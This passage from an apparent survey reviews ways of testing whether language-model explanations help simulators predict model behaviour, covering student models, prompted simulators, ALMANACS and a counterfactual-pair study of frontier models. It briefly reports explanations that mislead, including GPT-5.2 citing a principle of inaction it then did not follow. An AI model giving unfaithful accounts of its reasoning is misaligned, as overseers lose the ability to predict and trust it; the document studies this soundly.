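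Pruthi and colleagues first tested whether students could learn from explanations at all, using film reviews in which human annotators had marked the passages that supported their verdict. A student based on BERT-base, a pretrained language model, reached 75.5 per cent accuracy after training on 600 reviews without the marks. With the marks, it reached 81.5 per cent through attention regularization and 75.2 per cent through multitask learning, so the benefit of the explanations depended on how training used them. With 1,200 reviews, multitask learning produced a gain of 1.4 points. The student's accuracy fell as the researchers randomly deleted more of the human marks (a correlation of −0.72).

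### Which explanations helped the students

The task model in the main experiment was another BERT-base model, which classified film reviews with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Seven methods each marked the top tenth of the words in a review, so they all passed on the same number. They included LIME, the task model's own attention weights, and several methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. There were also two controls. One marked random words, and the other, a trivial method, marked the first tenth of the review if the verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative.

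The table gives simulation accuracy for selected methods and students. BERT-large is a larger version of BERT-base. The BiLSTM is an older kind of network that processes text word by word in both directions and has no attention mechanism.

| Explanation | BERT-base, attention regularization, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 | BERT-large, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
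| None | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.7% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 75.8% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 94.0% | 94.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 94.1% | 94.6% | 79.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 78.1% |

Attention weights ranked first for both BERT students under both training methods. With 1,000 reviews and attention highlights, BERT-base predicted the task model slightly better than it did with 4,000 reviews and no explanations, so adding the highlights helped about as much as quadrupling the data. Integrated gradients ranked next overall, while LIME and the simplest gradient method did poorly. The trivial highlights, which would give a perfect score if the student could see them at test time, lowered BERT-base's score by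 almost nine points under attention regularization.

Attention highlights may have an unfair advantage when the training procedure adjusts attention directly. Pruthi and colleagues reply that these highlights also improved the BiLSTM, which has no attention to adjust, by up to 7.0 points. The controls weaken this reply, because random highlights raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 4.7 points and trivial ones by 6.3, although the paper marks neither gain as statistically significant. Learning a second task may have helped the BiLSTM whatever the highlights contained. The 2.3-point advantage of attention highlights over random ones is therefore a better estimate of what their content added than the full 7.0 points.

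The students' ranking also differs from the one that standard faithfulness measures give. LIME came first both when the measure deleted the highlighted words and when it kept only them. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME fitting its linear model to the task model's outputs on similarly damaged text.

### How far the ranking depends on the student

Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion depends on the student, its learning procedure and the number of training examples. To measure this dependence, they compared rankings of methods using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of methods that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

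| What changed | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| The student, with attention regularization | 0.65 |
| The student, with multitask learning | 0.47 |
| The learning procedure, with the same student | 0.64 |
| Either or both (all 21 pairs of settings) | 0.52 |

They describe this agreement as moderate to high. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.52 means that two settings put about 76 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some of the individual values behind the averages are low. Switching between the two learning procedures barely changed the ranking for a BiLSTM with added attention (0.89) but changed it a good deal for BERT-base (0.35). With multitask learning, the rankings from BERT-large and the plain BiLSTM had a $\tau$ of only 0.28.

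For example, under multitask learning, the gradient-based method DeepLIFT ranked second of ten conditions with BERT-large but tied for last with BERT-base. Its highlights raised BERT-large's accuracy by about a point and lowered BERT-base's by 1.6 points, though neither change was statistically significant with 4,000 reviews. Whether DeepLIFT appeared to help would therefore have depended on which student was tested.

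Changes to a student's size and training settings appear to matter less. Pruthi and colleagues report an average $\tau$ of 0.95 across five versions of the BiLSTM with attention. That figure looks too high, because recomputing $\tau$ from the rankings they print for four of the five versions gives an average of about 0.66.

The number of examples affects the size of the gain as well as the ranking. In a question-answering experiment, the explanations linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that referred to the same thing, and training rewarded the student for attending to those links. The gain was 7.9 points of F1, a measure of word overlap between two answers, with 250 examples. It fell to 2.9 points with 4,000 and disappeared with 16,000. With enough examples, a student can learn from the outputs alone what it would have learned from the explanations, so a gain of zero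 may mean only that the student had plenty of data.

Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over varied students, learning procedures and training sizes, and checking the results with the intended users where possible. The separate results are also worth reporting, because an average alone would hide cases like DeepLIFT.

### Students that see explanations when tested

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, instead gave students the explanations during both training and testing. They compared highlights of single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. In fact-checking, for example, a pair might join a phrase in the claim to the phrase in the evidence that bears on it. The task models were fine-tuned versions of two small language models, BERT-base and BART-base, and each student had the same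 architecture as its task model. The student read the input with the important words in angle brackets, numbered by importance, while the baseline student read the plain input.

Pairs of phrases gave the best result in 9 of 12 comparisons, with gains of up to 7.9 F1 points. Sun and colleagues kept the number of distinct words given to each student about the same for every kind of explanation, so the phrases' advantage didn't come merely from covering more text.

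Such highlights can leak the output even though they add nothing to the input, contrary to what Sun and colleagues argue. The trivial highlights in Pruthi's experiment contain only words from the review, yet their position reveals the verdict. Real highlights can do the same less blatantly. If a review contains both praise and complaints and the method marks only the complaints, the student can guess that the verdict was negative. Sun and colleagues don't correct for leakage, for example by using leakage-adjusted simulatability, so it may account for some of the 7.9 points.

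Pruthi's design tests whether explanations of past decisions help a student predict decisions that no one has explained yet, which is the applicant's situation. The design with explanations at test time measures whether a trained reader can recover a decision from its explanation. A real user who has the explanation usually has the output too, so there is nothing left to predict. The second design is therefore more useful for finding out what an explanation contains than what a user would learn from it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that reprints the framework, concludes that no single evaluation metric is sufficient across all tasks.

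### Whether students predict what people do

Sun and colleagues use student models as a stand-in for people, citing Pruthi's paper for a strong correlation between automated simulatability and human studies, but Pruthi's own human study did not find one. Thirty crowdworkers each received 60 film reviews, 40 of them with highlights to learn from, and guessed the task model's verdict on the other 20. The task model had misclassified half of the reviews. Workers averaged 69 per cent accuracy with attention highlights, 68 per cent with LIME and 75 per cent with random highlights, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

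The study was too small to be evidence against the students' ranking either. Each group of ten workers made 200 predictions, so the standard error is about three points even before allowing for differences between workers. The BERT students mostly gained less than three points from attention highlights, so the study would probably have been too small to detect an equal benefit in people.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), who are not the group that made the argument about intuitions, designed the method in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* to track human results more closely. The researcher first specifies what a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation, and the question the participant would answer. An ordinary machine-learning model, called an algorithmic agent, then trains on many such cases with the correct answers, as participants do in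 the practice phase of a study. Its accuracy on new cases shows how well the information supports an answer. The researcher trains a separate agent for each explanation method, and the agent sees the explanations during the test.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation of the income classifier from Hase and Bansal's study, using the human results from that study. In the second, participants said whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased and the other stayed the same. The third was to find a fault in the training data, where the average age had replaced some people's real ages. For each of the last two tasks, they recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned 20 to each condition.

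| Task | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 99.8% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.5% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 83.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
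| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The agents had 32 training cases in the first task and 16 in the second. In the third, each case contained 1,000 data points, which people saw as scatter plots.

Explanations that gave the agents a large advantage also gave people one. The agents' scores also reflected that LIME is much better than SHAP for the second task and much worse for the third. But people scored between 7 and 36 points below the agents, and small gaps between agents are unreliable. In the second task, for example, agents with 16 training cases did slightly worse with SHAP than with no explanation, while agents with 1,000 did slightly better. Chen and colleagues warn against treating an agent's accuracy as an estimate of an explanation's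 value to people, and propose using the method to choose which explanations to test in a human study.

People who saw SHAP in the second task did worse than chance. A positive SHAP score means that a feature's current value pushes the output up, but raising the feature further could still lower the output. People may have assumed that raising it would also raise the output. An agent starts with no assumptions about what a score means, so SHAP can be useless to it without misleading it.

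The comparison for forward simulation is weaker than it looks because its human figures cover all of Hase and Bansal's tests on income records, including the counterfactual ones. Participants in their forward test also didn't see explanations of the inputs they had to predict, whereas the agent did. The new human studies match the agents' conditions much better.

Chen and colleagues contrast their results with Pruthi's, where the human and automated findings diverged. They point out that Pruthi's protocol was not designed to reproduce what a human participant sees. This describes the design difference fairly, but the tasks also differed in difficulty. In Chen's second task, LIME's weights nearly give the answer, so after 15 practice cases many people could learn to read it off. Pruthi's workers had to infer how a classifier behaved from 40 film reviews and apply what they had learned without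 help.

### The same explanations in a prompt and in training

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* gave the same explanations to a prompted language model and to a trained student. The task models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, three small open models, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage. Each of the 1,204 test cases paired two questions about one passage, and the simulator had to predict the answer to the second. The explanations, which concerned the answer to the first question, were of six types:

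- The sentence template quotes the sentence of the passage that most influenced the answer. A method called MExGen finds it by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect.
- The token template names only the most influential word.
- The hybrid template gives both the sentence and the word.
- For the rewritten version, GPT-4o-mini turns the same evidence into one fluent sentence.
- For the post-hoc explanation, the task model answers first and then justifies its answer.
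- For the chain of thought, the task model reasons step by step before it answers.

The prompted simulator was GPT-5-mini. The student was Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, which trained on the task model's answers with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{ans}} + \lambda L_{\text{exp}}$$

where $L_{\text{ans}}$ penalises errors in the answer and $L_{\text{exp}}$ penalises departures from the explanation's wording. The baseline student also had to write out some reasoning, but with $\lambda = 0$, so nothing in training corrected what it wrote. At test time both students saw the passage and the second question without an explanation.

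The table shows the gains for two of the task models, in percentage points of exactly matching answers.

| Explanation | Llama: prompted simulator | Llama: student | Mistral: prompted simulator | Mistral: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence template | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
| Hybrid template | +8.9 | −1.0 | +8.1 | +0.1 |
| Token template | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten | +1.7 | −0.7 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
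| Post-hoc | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

The sentence template was the second-best explanation for GPT-5-mini but did not help the students. The same was true with Qwen2.5-7B as the task model, where the template's gains were 14.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.2 for the students. With Llama as the task model, the Spearman correlation between the rankings of the six explanations for GPT-5-mini and for the students is about 0.09 (1 would mean the same order, −1 the reverse). It falls to −0.6 if the chain of thought is left out, although students trained on the other five explanations had such similar results that their order may be noise.

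The paper instead correlates the two tests' rankings of results across task models and scoring measures, separately for each type of explanation. The correlation is strongly positive for chains of thought and weak or negative for the template-based attributions. Three task models and two measures give at most six values per type, and many of the students' gains are almost exactly zero, so the individual correlations are fragile. The drop from 16.9 points to −1.0 is better evidence that the two tests disagree.

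The gains also depended on the prompted simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, Llama's chains of thought still gave a gain of 17.9 points, but the gain from the sentence template fell to 3.9. Much of the information in the chains of thought was not specific to the model that wrote them. When GPT-5-mini predicted one task model's answers using another's chain of thought, it kept between 79 and 98 per cent of the gain.

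### Why a helpful text can be a poor training signal

Part of the disagreement comes from the simulators having different inputs. The paper describes the passage as part of the simulator's input, but the prompts it prints for GPT-5-mini contain only the two questions, the first answer and, in one condition, the explanation. If those prompts are complete, an explanation that quotes the passage would give GPT-5-mini text it didn't otherwise have, while the student already reads the whole passage. In one case, without an explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed that the Office of Eastern Medicine dated from 1890. When given the task model's chain of thought, which included the fact that the passage referred only to an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly changed its prediction to "not answerable". A student could have found that fact in the passage.

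The choice of sentence mattered, so seeing more of the passage can't be the whole reason. For Llama, randomly chosen sentences gave GPT-5-mini a gain of 4.5 points, against 16.9 for the ones MExGen selected. But even a well-chosen sentence gives information about only one passage. A prompted simulator can use it on the next question about that passage, whereas a student has to find a pattern across thousands of such sentences that still applies when explanations are no longer provided. If that pattern is only that the task model relies on the sentence containing the answer, the student can learn it from the answers alone.

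Training on an explanation may also make the answer harder to learn. A student that learns to reproduce the sentence template has to copy about 36 words, including the same opening phrase every time, alongside an answer of a few words. Pruthi's multitask students had a similar extra task, which may be why they needed more examples than the students trained with attention regularization before human highlights helped them.

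A chain of thought demonstrates a procedure for getting from a passage to an answer, which the student can reuse on new questions. This fits the 15.3-point gain with Llama. The student could also become better at answering questions in general, and so agree with the task model more often without having learned anything specific to that model. With Mistral, training on the short post-hoc explanations worked better than training on the chains of thought, even though the post-hoc explanations had helped GPT-5-mini far less.

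## Language models as simulators

Recruiting people is expensive, and a student model has to train on hundreds or thousands of the task model's outputs before it can predict new ones. A prompted language model can read one explanation in plain English and make a prediction without that training. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace the people who read a model's explanation and predict its answers to related questions.

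A language model can replace a human simulator only if it draws the same conclusions from an explanation as a person would, and fills any gaps in the explanation with what a person would know. The second assumption is harder to defend, because the simulator may have learned from much the same text as the task model and so share beliefs with it that a person doesn't.

### Precision and generality

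Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who takes this literally expects another "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If the model correctly answers "no", its explanation has misled the reader, whereas an incorrect "yes" would be what the explanation led the reader to expect.

To run this test at scale, Chen and colleagues had language models write six or ten new questions for each explanation. A reader then decided which answer the explanation implied for each question, or that it implied none. Write $h_e(x')$ for the answer the reader infers from explanation $e$ for the new question $x'$, and $C^*$ for the set of questions that have such an answer. Precision is the share of these on which the task model $f$ gives the inferred answer:

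$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}\{h_e(x') = f(x')\}$$

Generality measures how varied those questions are. It is one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between two of them, where $\alpha$ might be the proportion of words they share:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x' \neq x''}\big[\alpha(x', x'')\big]$$

"Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions. Generality and precision were almost uncorrelated in the experiments, so explanations that applied more widely did not tend to be more or less reliable.

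Unlike simulatability gain, precision has no baseline and depends on a rule for how people use the explanation. Chen and colleagues told people to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to use their own knowledge only for what it left out. Without that rule, a reader might ignore the explanation, expect GPT-4 to know about penguins, and correctly predict "no". Precision would count the bird explanation as a failure, but a test that let people predict freely would record no harm from it.

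### How closely GPT-4 matched people

People often disagree about what an explanation implies. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some readers thought this settled whether turtles outlive sharks, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation didn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

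Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two datasets were StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and Stanford Human Preference, where the task is to identify which of two replies to an online post people preferred.

| Dataset | Two people | GPT-3.5 and a person | GPT-4 and a person |
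|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Stanford Human Preference | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4's predictions agreed with people's about as well as people's predictions agreed with one another. GPT-4 also agreed with people more on questions where people agreed more among themselves, with a correlation of 0.398. Chen and colleagues kept human simulators for StrategyQA but used GPT-4 alone for the preference data, where people agreed with one another least. When two people agree only slightly more than chance would predict, the fact that GPT-4 matches that level is not strong evidence that it uses explanations as people do. Agreement on predictions also doesn't show that GPT-4 and people gain equally from an explanation, because their accuracy without the explanation may differ.

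On the preference data, GPT-4 also predicted its own answers from its own explanations, which could have inflated its score. Its explanations were 6.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5's on that data and 5.5 points more precise on StrategyQA, where people made the predictions, so any advantage from simulating itself was probably small.

Newer models have replaced both models, whose scores are mainly of historical interest. On StrategyQA, the precision of the two older models' explanations ranged from 77 to 84 per cent, and it made little difference whether they reasoned before answering or explained afterwards. In a separate comparison that Chen and colleagues added for the 2024 version, people's explanations of their own answers reached 91.5 per cent, against 82.8 per cent for GPT-4's on the same questions.

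The finding that has lasted best is that people's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012, or 0.021 by rank). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

The evidence against a strong relationship is better than the evidence against a modest one. Each correlation compared only four explanations of the same input, and on StrategyQA each explanation had about six usable questions. With so few questions, a precision of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 16 points, more than twice the largest difference between the systems' averages. The 2023 version claims that the result could not be explained by noise in either measure, but the 2024 version claims this only for the plausibility ratings. Still, Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings did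 not predict well whether explanations helped them.

### Questions that test knowledge

Mayne and colleagues use an example from Chen's work to show how a simulation test can measure something other than what it is meant to. A task model gives the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The simulator must predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation provides the method and the pea's weight, but the simulator also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

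If the simulator misidentifies that belief, its prediction can fail even though the explanation is faithful. If the simulator and the task model both encode that a dollar bill weighs about a gram, the prediction will succeed partly because they share this information. Subtracting a no-explanation baseline doesn't solve the problem. A simulator that encodes the bill's weight may still need the explanation to identify the task model's belief about the pea, and it can use that belief only because it already encodes the bill's weight.

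The same problem is harder to avoid when the task model writes long answers. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues extended the test to news summaries and medical advice in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025). No one can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they had GPT-4 Turbo break each explanation into points. If the explanation is that a summary should include the key event and any quotations, and a new article contains both, the reader expects both in the new summary. Precision is the share of expected points that appear in that summary.

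With human annotators, precision for GPT-4 Turbo's explanations was 0.81 to 0.89 on summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 on medical advice. In a larger automated evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, precision was 0.66 to 0.93 on summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 on medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits tasks requiring a skill better than tasks requiring knowledge. They imagine a user with chest pain during exercise who gets advice from a model to warm up and exercise less hard. If the user adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice may be to stop taking it. The explanation of the first answer would not lead a reader to expect this, because it never mentioned the link between caffeine and palpitations.

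Some of the difference between the tasks comes from the measurement process. GPT-4 Turbo broke down 96 per cent of the summary explanations correctly but only 57 per cent of the medical ones, and just 52 of its 90 new medical questions contained every detail needed for a prediction. It did better on the judgements it took over from people. On medical advice, its average kappa with human annotators was 0.65, compared with 0.74 between annotators.

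The high scores on summaries also need a baseline. News summaries usually include the key event, and the prompt told the models to keep their explanations abstract, so many of the expected points would apply to almost any article. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* provides a baseline for StrategyQA by testing people and language models before and after they see explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

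### ALMANACS and explanations of earlier examples

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of explanation against a baseline and found no benefit. Its yes-or-no questions covered twelve topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas, sycophancy and power seeking. The questions had no objective answers, so that an explanation couldn't help just by teaching the simulator the subject. If the questions were about calculus and the task model usually got them right, a calculus lesson would help the simulator predict the model's answers without containing any information about the model.

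Each topic has 15 templates. A template is a short scenario with five blanks, and each blank can take 15 values. The training questions use only some of those values, and the test questions include new ones, so the simulator can't succeed just by interpolating between cases it has seen. The simulator, GPT-4, reads the ten training questions most similar to the test question and the task model's answers to them. In the test condition, it also reads an explanation of each answer. It never sees an explanation for the test question itself, which prevents label leakage.

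GPT-4 has to predict the probability that the task model will answer "yes". If the true probability is $y$ and the prediction is $\hat{y}$, the error is the KL divergence, averaged over the test questions:

$$y \log \frac{y}{\hat{y}} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-\hat{y}}$$

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. The task models were Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

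| Information in the prompt | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Ten questions and answers | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| With a similar question that got a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| With the model's own reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the words that received most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| With the words that integrated gradients ranked highest | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the version without explanations. The model's own reasoning appears to have increased the error in predictions of Vicuna, but most of the increase comes from one topic, situational awareness, where the error rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

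To check that GPT-4 could use a good explanation, Mills and colleagues replaced the task model with a simple formula that weighted the five blanks. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without explanations, 0.30 with a vague description of how each blank mattered, and 0.16 with the actual weights. GPT-4 can therefore use explanations when its error without them is large, but the benchmark might still miss a small benefit when ten examples have already brought the error down to 0.10 or less.

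Mills and colleagues also paid ten people to make predictions on five of the topics. Overall, no explanation clearly helped people either. GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost all the topics and explanation types, but some explanations helped people predict hiring decisions without helping GPT-4. GPT-4's error on that topic was only 0.02 without explanations, leaving almost no room for improvement. Mills and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to supplement human studies.

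### A consistent gain on real records

Mayne and colleagues wanted a test of faithfulness that would remain useful as models improved. An older method added a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the hint's influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues write in a summary of their work that newer models no longer follow such hints reliably enough for the method to detect much. A simulation test avoids this problem because even a very capable model has to change its answer when the relevant facts change.

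Each of the 18 task models answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions and explained its answers. The models ranged from Qwen 3 0.6B, a tiny open model, to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the end of 2025. The questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

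They paired real records from the same dataset instead of having a language model invent changed inputs. Paired records could differ in at most two features (a Hamming distance of 2). For example, two patients might differ only in age and type of chest pain. Such pairs avoid medically absurd combinations and are similar enough for the explanation of the first record to be relevant to the second. For the moral dilemmas, which came from a dataset called Moral Machines, they paired scenarios that raised the same type of choice but involved different characters. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

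Five language models acted as simulators, and the table gives their average results for six of the task models.

| Task model | Baseline | With explanations | Simulatability gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | +3.8 points | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | +10.3 points | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | +10.8 points | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | +9.6 points | 34.7% |
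| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | +7.4 points | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | +7.8 points | 30.8% |

The 18 models had normalized gains of 11 to 37 per cent, so explanations from the best-scoring models removed about a third of the simulators' errors. Mayne and colleagues got similar results with three differently worded prompts for Qwen 3 32B on the datasets where they tried them.

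The gains do not reliably show which model explains itself best. Gemma 3 4B had a much larger gain than Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model, but simulators given the explanations predicted the two almost equally well, at 81.2 and 81.4 per cent. The gains differ almost entirely because Claude's answers were easier to predict without explanations.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Across all task models, the normalized gain was 42.8 per cent on Pima Diabetes but only 6.0 per cent on Moral Machines. Explanations from all the Gemma 3 models made predictions significantly worse on Moral Machines, and the normalized gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4 per cent. A positive average therefore doesn't mean that a model's explanations improve predictions in every domain.

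### Results by simulator and by baseline

The results for each simulator show how much the average depends on the choice of simulator. False changes are the share of the task model's unchanged answers for which the simulator predicted a change. The normalized gains are calculated from the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report.

| Simulator | Baseline | With explanations | Normalized gain | False changes without explanations | False changes with explanations |
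|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in both conditions but gained less than half as many points as the other three. They also made about a sixth as many predictions, so the five models may not have been compared on the same cases. *Would this change your answer?* also found that explanations helped weak simulators more than strong ones, although in this comparison the strong ones still gained.

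Much of the gain seems to come from fewer false predictions that the answer would change. Without an explanation, simulators apparently treated small differences between records as a sign of a change. If the task models kept their original answer in half of the pairs, the drop in these false predictions would account for about 9 of the 12 points that Qwen3-32B gained as a simulator, and nearly 3 of the 5 that Gemini 3 Flash gained. It would account for more if the task models kept their answer more often.

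An explanation might keep a simulator from wrongly predicting a changed answer by identifying the features that matter to the task model, or merely by making the first answer sound settled. In the second case, the simulator would predict fewer changes without any information about what causes them. Mayne and colleagues tested a version of this worry by substituting other models' explanations of the same answer, which helped slightly less than the model's own. Reporting gains separately for pairs where the answer changed and pairs where it stayed the same would also help test it, since an explanation that only made the first answer sound settled would lower accuracy where the answer changed.

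The simulators agreed fairly well on which task models had the highest normalized gains. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.75, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of simulators. Mayne and colleagues also report a W of 0.95 between groups of four simulators, but this is less informative because any two groups of four drawn from the same five simulators share three members.

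Changing the baseline altered the ranking much more. In a further experiment with the Qwen 3 models, the baseline simulator saw only the second record, without the first record or the task model's answer to it. Gains over this lower baseline were again positive, but Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the smallest gain in the main test, now had the largest. This model gave the same answer to nearly every question in a dataset, so a simulator that saw one answer could usually predict the next, and the explanations added little. Gains over the new baseline measure the combined effect of the answer and the explanation.

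### Misleading explanations and unpredictable answers

In one of the moral dilemmas, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, explaining that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, killing the men again. Anyone who had relied on its explanation would have predicted that it would do nothing in both cases.

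Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. By this measure, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, with the smallest models at the top of that range and most of the leading ones at 6 to 9 per cent. The label is too strong, because the measure also counts cases that all five simulators would have got wrong without the explanation. Counting cases where simulators switched from a right prediction to a wrong one would give better evidence of harm.

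Some wrong predictions are unavoidable, because a task model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by asking two of the task models the same questions many times and calculating the score of an imaginary simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. No simulator could do better on average without knowing how a particular run would turn out.

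| Task model | Measured normalized gain | Highest possible | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

Randomness explains some, but not most, of the shortfall, and it also affects comparisons between models. The two measured gains are nearly equal, but Qwen's explanations achieved a larger share of the possible gain because its less consistent answers lowered the maximum. A high score therefore requires a consistent task model as well as good explanations. Mayne and colleagues argue that a perfectly faithful model would mention its uncertainty in its explanations, but they never saw a model do this.

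### Why one test found nothing and the other a gain

ALMANACS and the test by Mayne and colleagues both compare a language model's predictions with and without explanations, yet only one found a consistent benefit. Chance is an unlikely reason, since ALMANACS has 9,000 test questions for each task model. The choice of error measure doesn't explain it either, because two other measures gave Mills and colleagues similar results. The designs differ in several other ways:

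| | ALMANACS | Mayne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the baseline | Ten, to similar questions | One, to the paired question |
| What the explanations cover | The ten similar questions | The paired question |
| Change between explained and tested input | New wording in a scenario, including unseen values | At most two features, except in moral dilemmas |
| Explanations | Four kinds, one written by the task model | Written by the task model |
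| Task models | Two small models from 2023 | 18 models, up to the leading ones of late 2025 |
| Simulators | GPT-4 | Five newer models |

How well a simulator predicts without explanations is probably an important factor in how much they help. GPT-4 could already infer a good deal about the task model's behavior from ten answers to similar questions, so explanations had to add to that. A single answer gives a simulator the verdict on a patient but little indication of whether age, cholesterol or chest pain decided it, and an explanation that names the deciding feature supplies that information. Pruthi and colleagues saw the same pattern in student models, which stopped gaining from explanations once they had enough examples.

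The distance between the explained case and the test case also matters. When Mayne and colleagues raised the limit on how many features could differ between paired records from one to three to five, the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B fell steadily. ALMANACS deliberately uses test questions that go beyond its training examples, so an explanation written for one scenario may have had little bearing on another.

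The subject matter supports the same conclusion, since Moral Machines, the dataset most like the ALMANACS questions, produced by far the smallest gain. When a model answers a question about a patient's records, its explanation can name a few features and give the direction in which each affects the answer. Its reasons for a moral choice may be harder to state in a way that applies to different people in a different situation.

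The weakness of the 2023 task models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, is a less convincing explanation on its own, because even Qwen 3 0.6B, with far fewer parameters than either, wrote explanations that helped. But Qwen 3 is a newer family, so the comparison can't rule out that Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna were bad at explaining themselves.

Neither experiment varies these features one at a time. The simplest way to test the role of the baseline would be to repeat the experiment on medical and business records with ten of the task model's answers in both conditions. If the gain shrank towards zero, explanations would still be useful to someone who has seen a single decision, such as a patient or a job applicant, but much less useful to an auditor with a log of past decisions.

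## Why the gain changes with the simulator

Shannon's information theory measures what a message could reveal to a reader with unlimited computing power. By that measure, an encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, although a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the unlimited reader with a limited one. The resulting measure depends on the reader by definition, which helps to explain why a simulatability gain depends on the simulator.

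### Usable information

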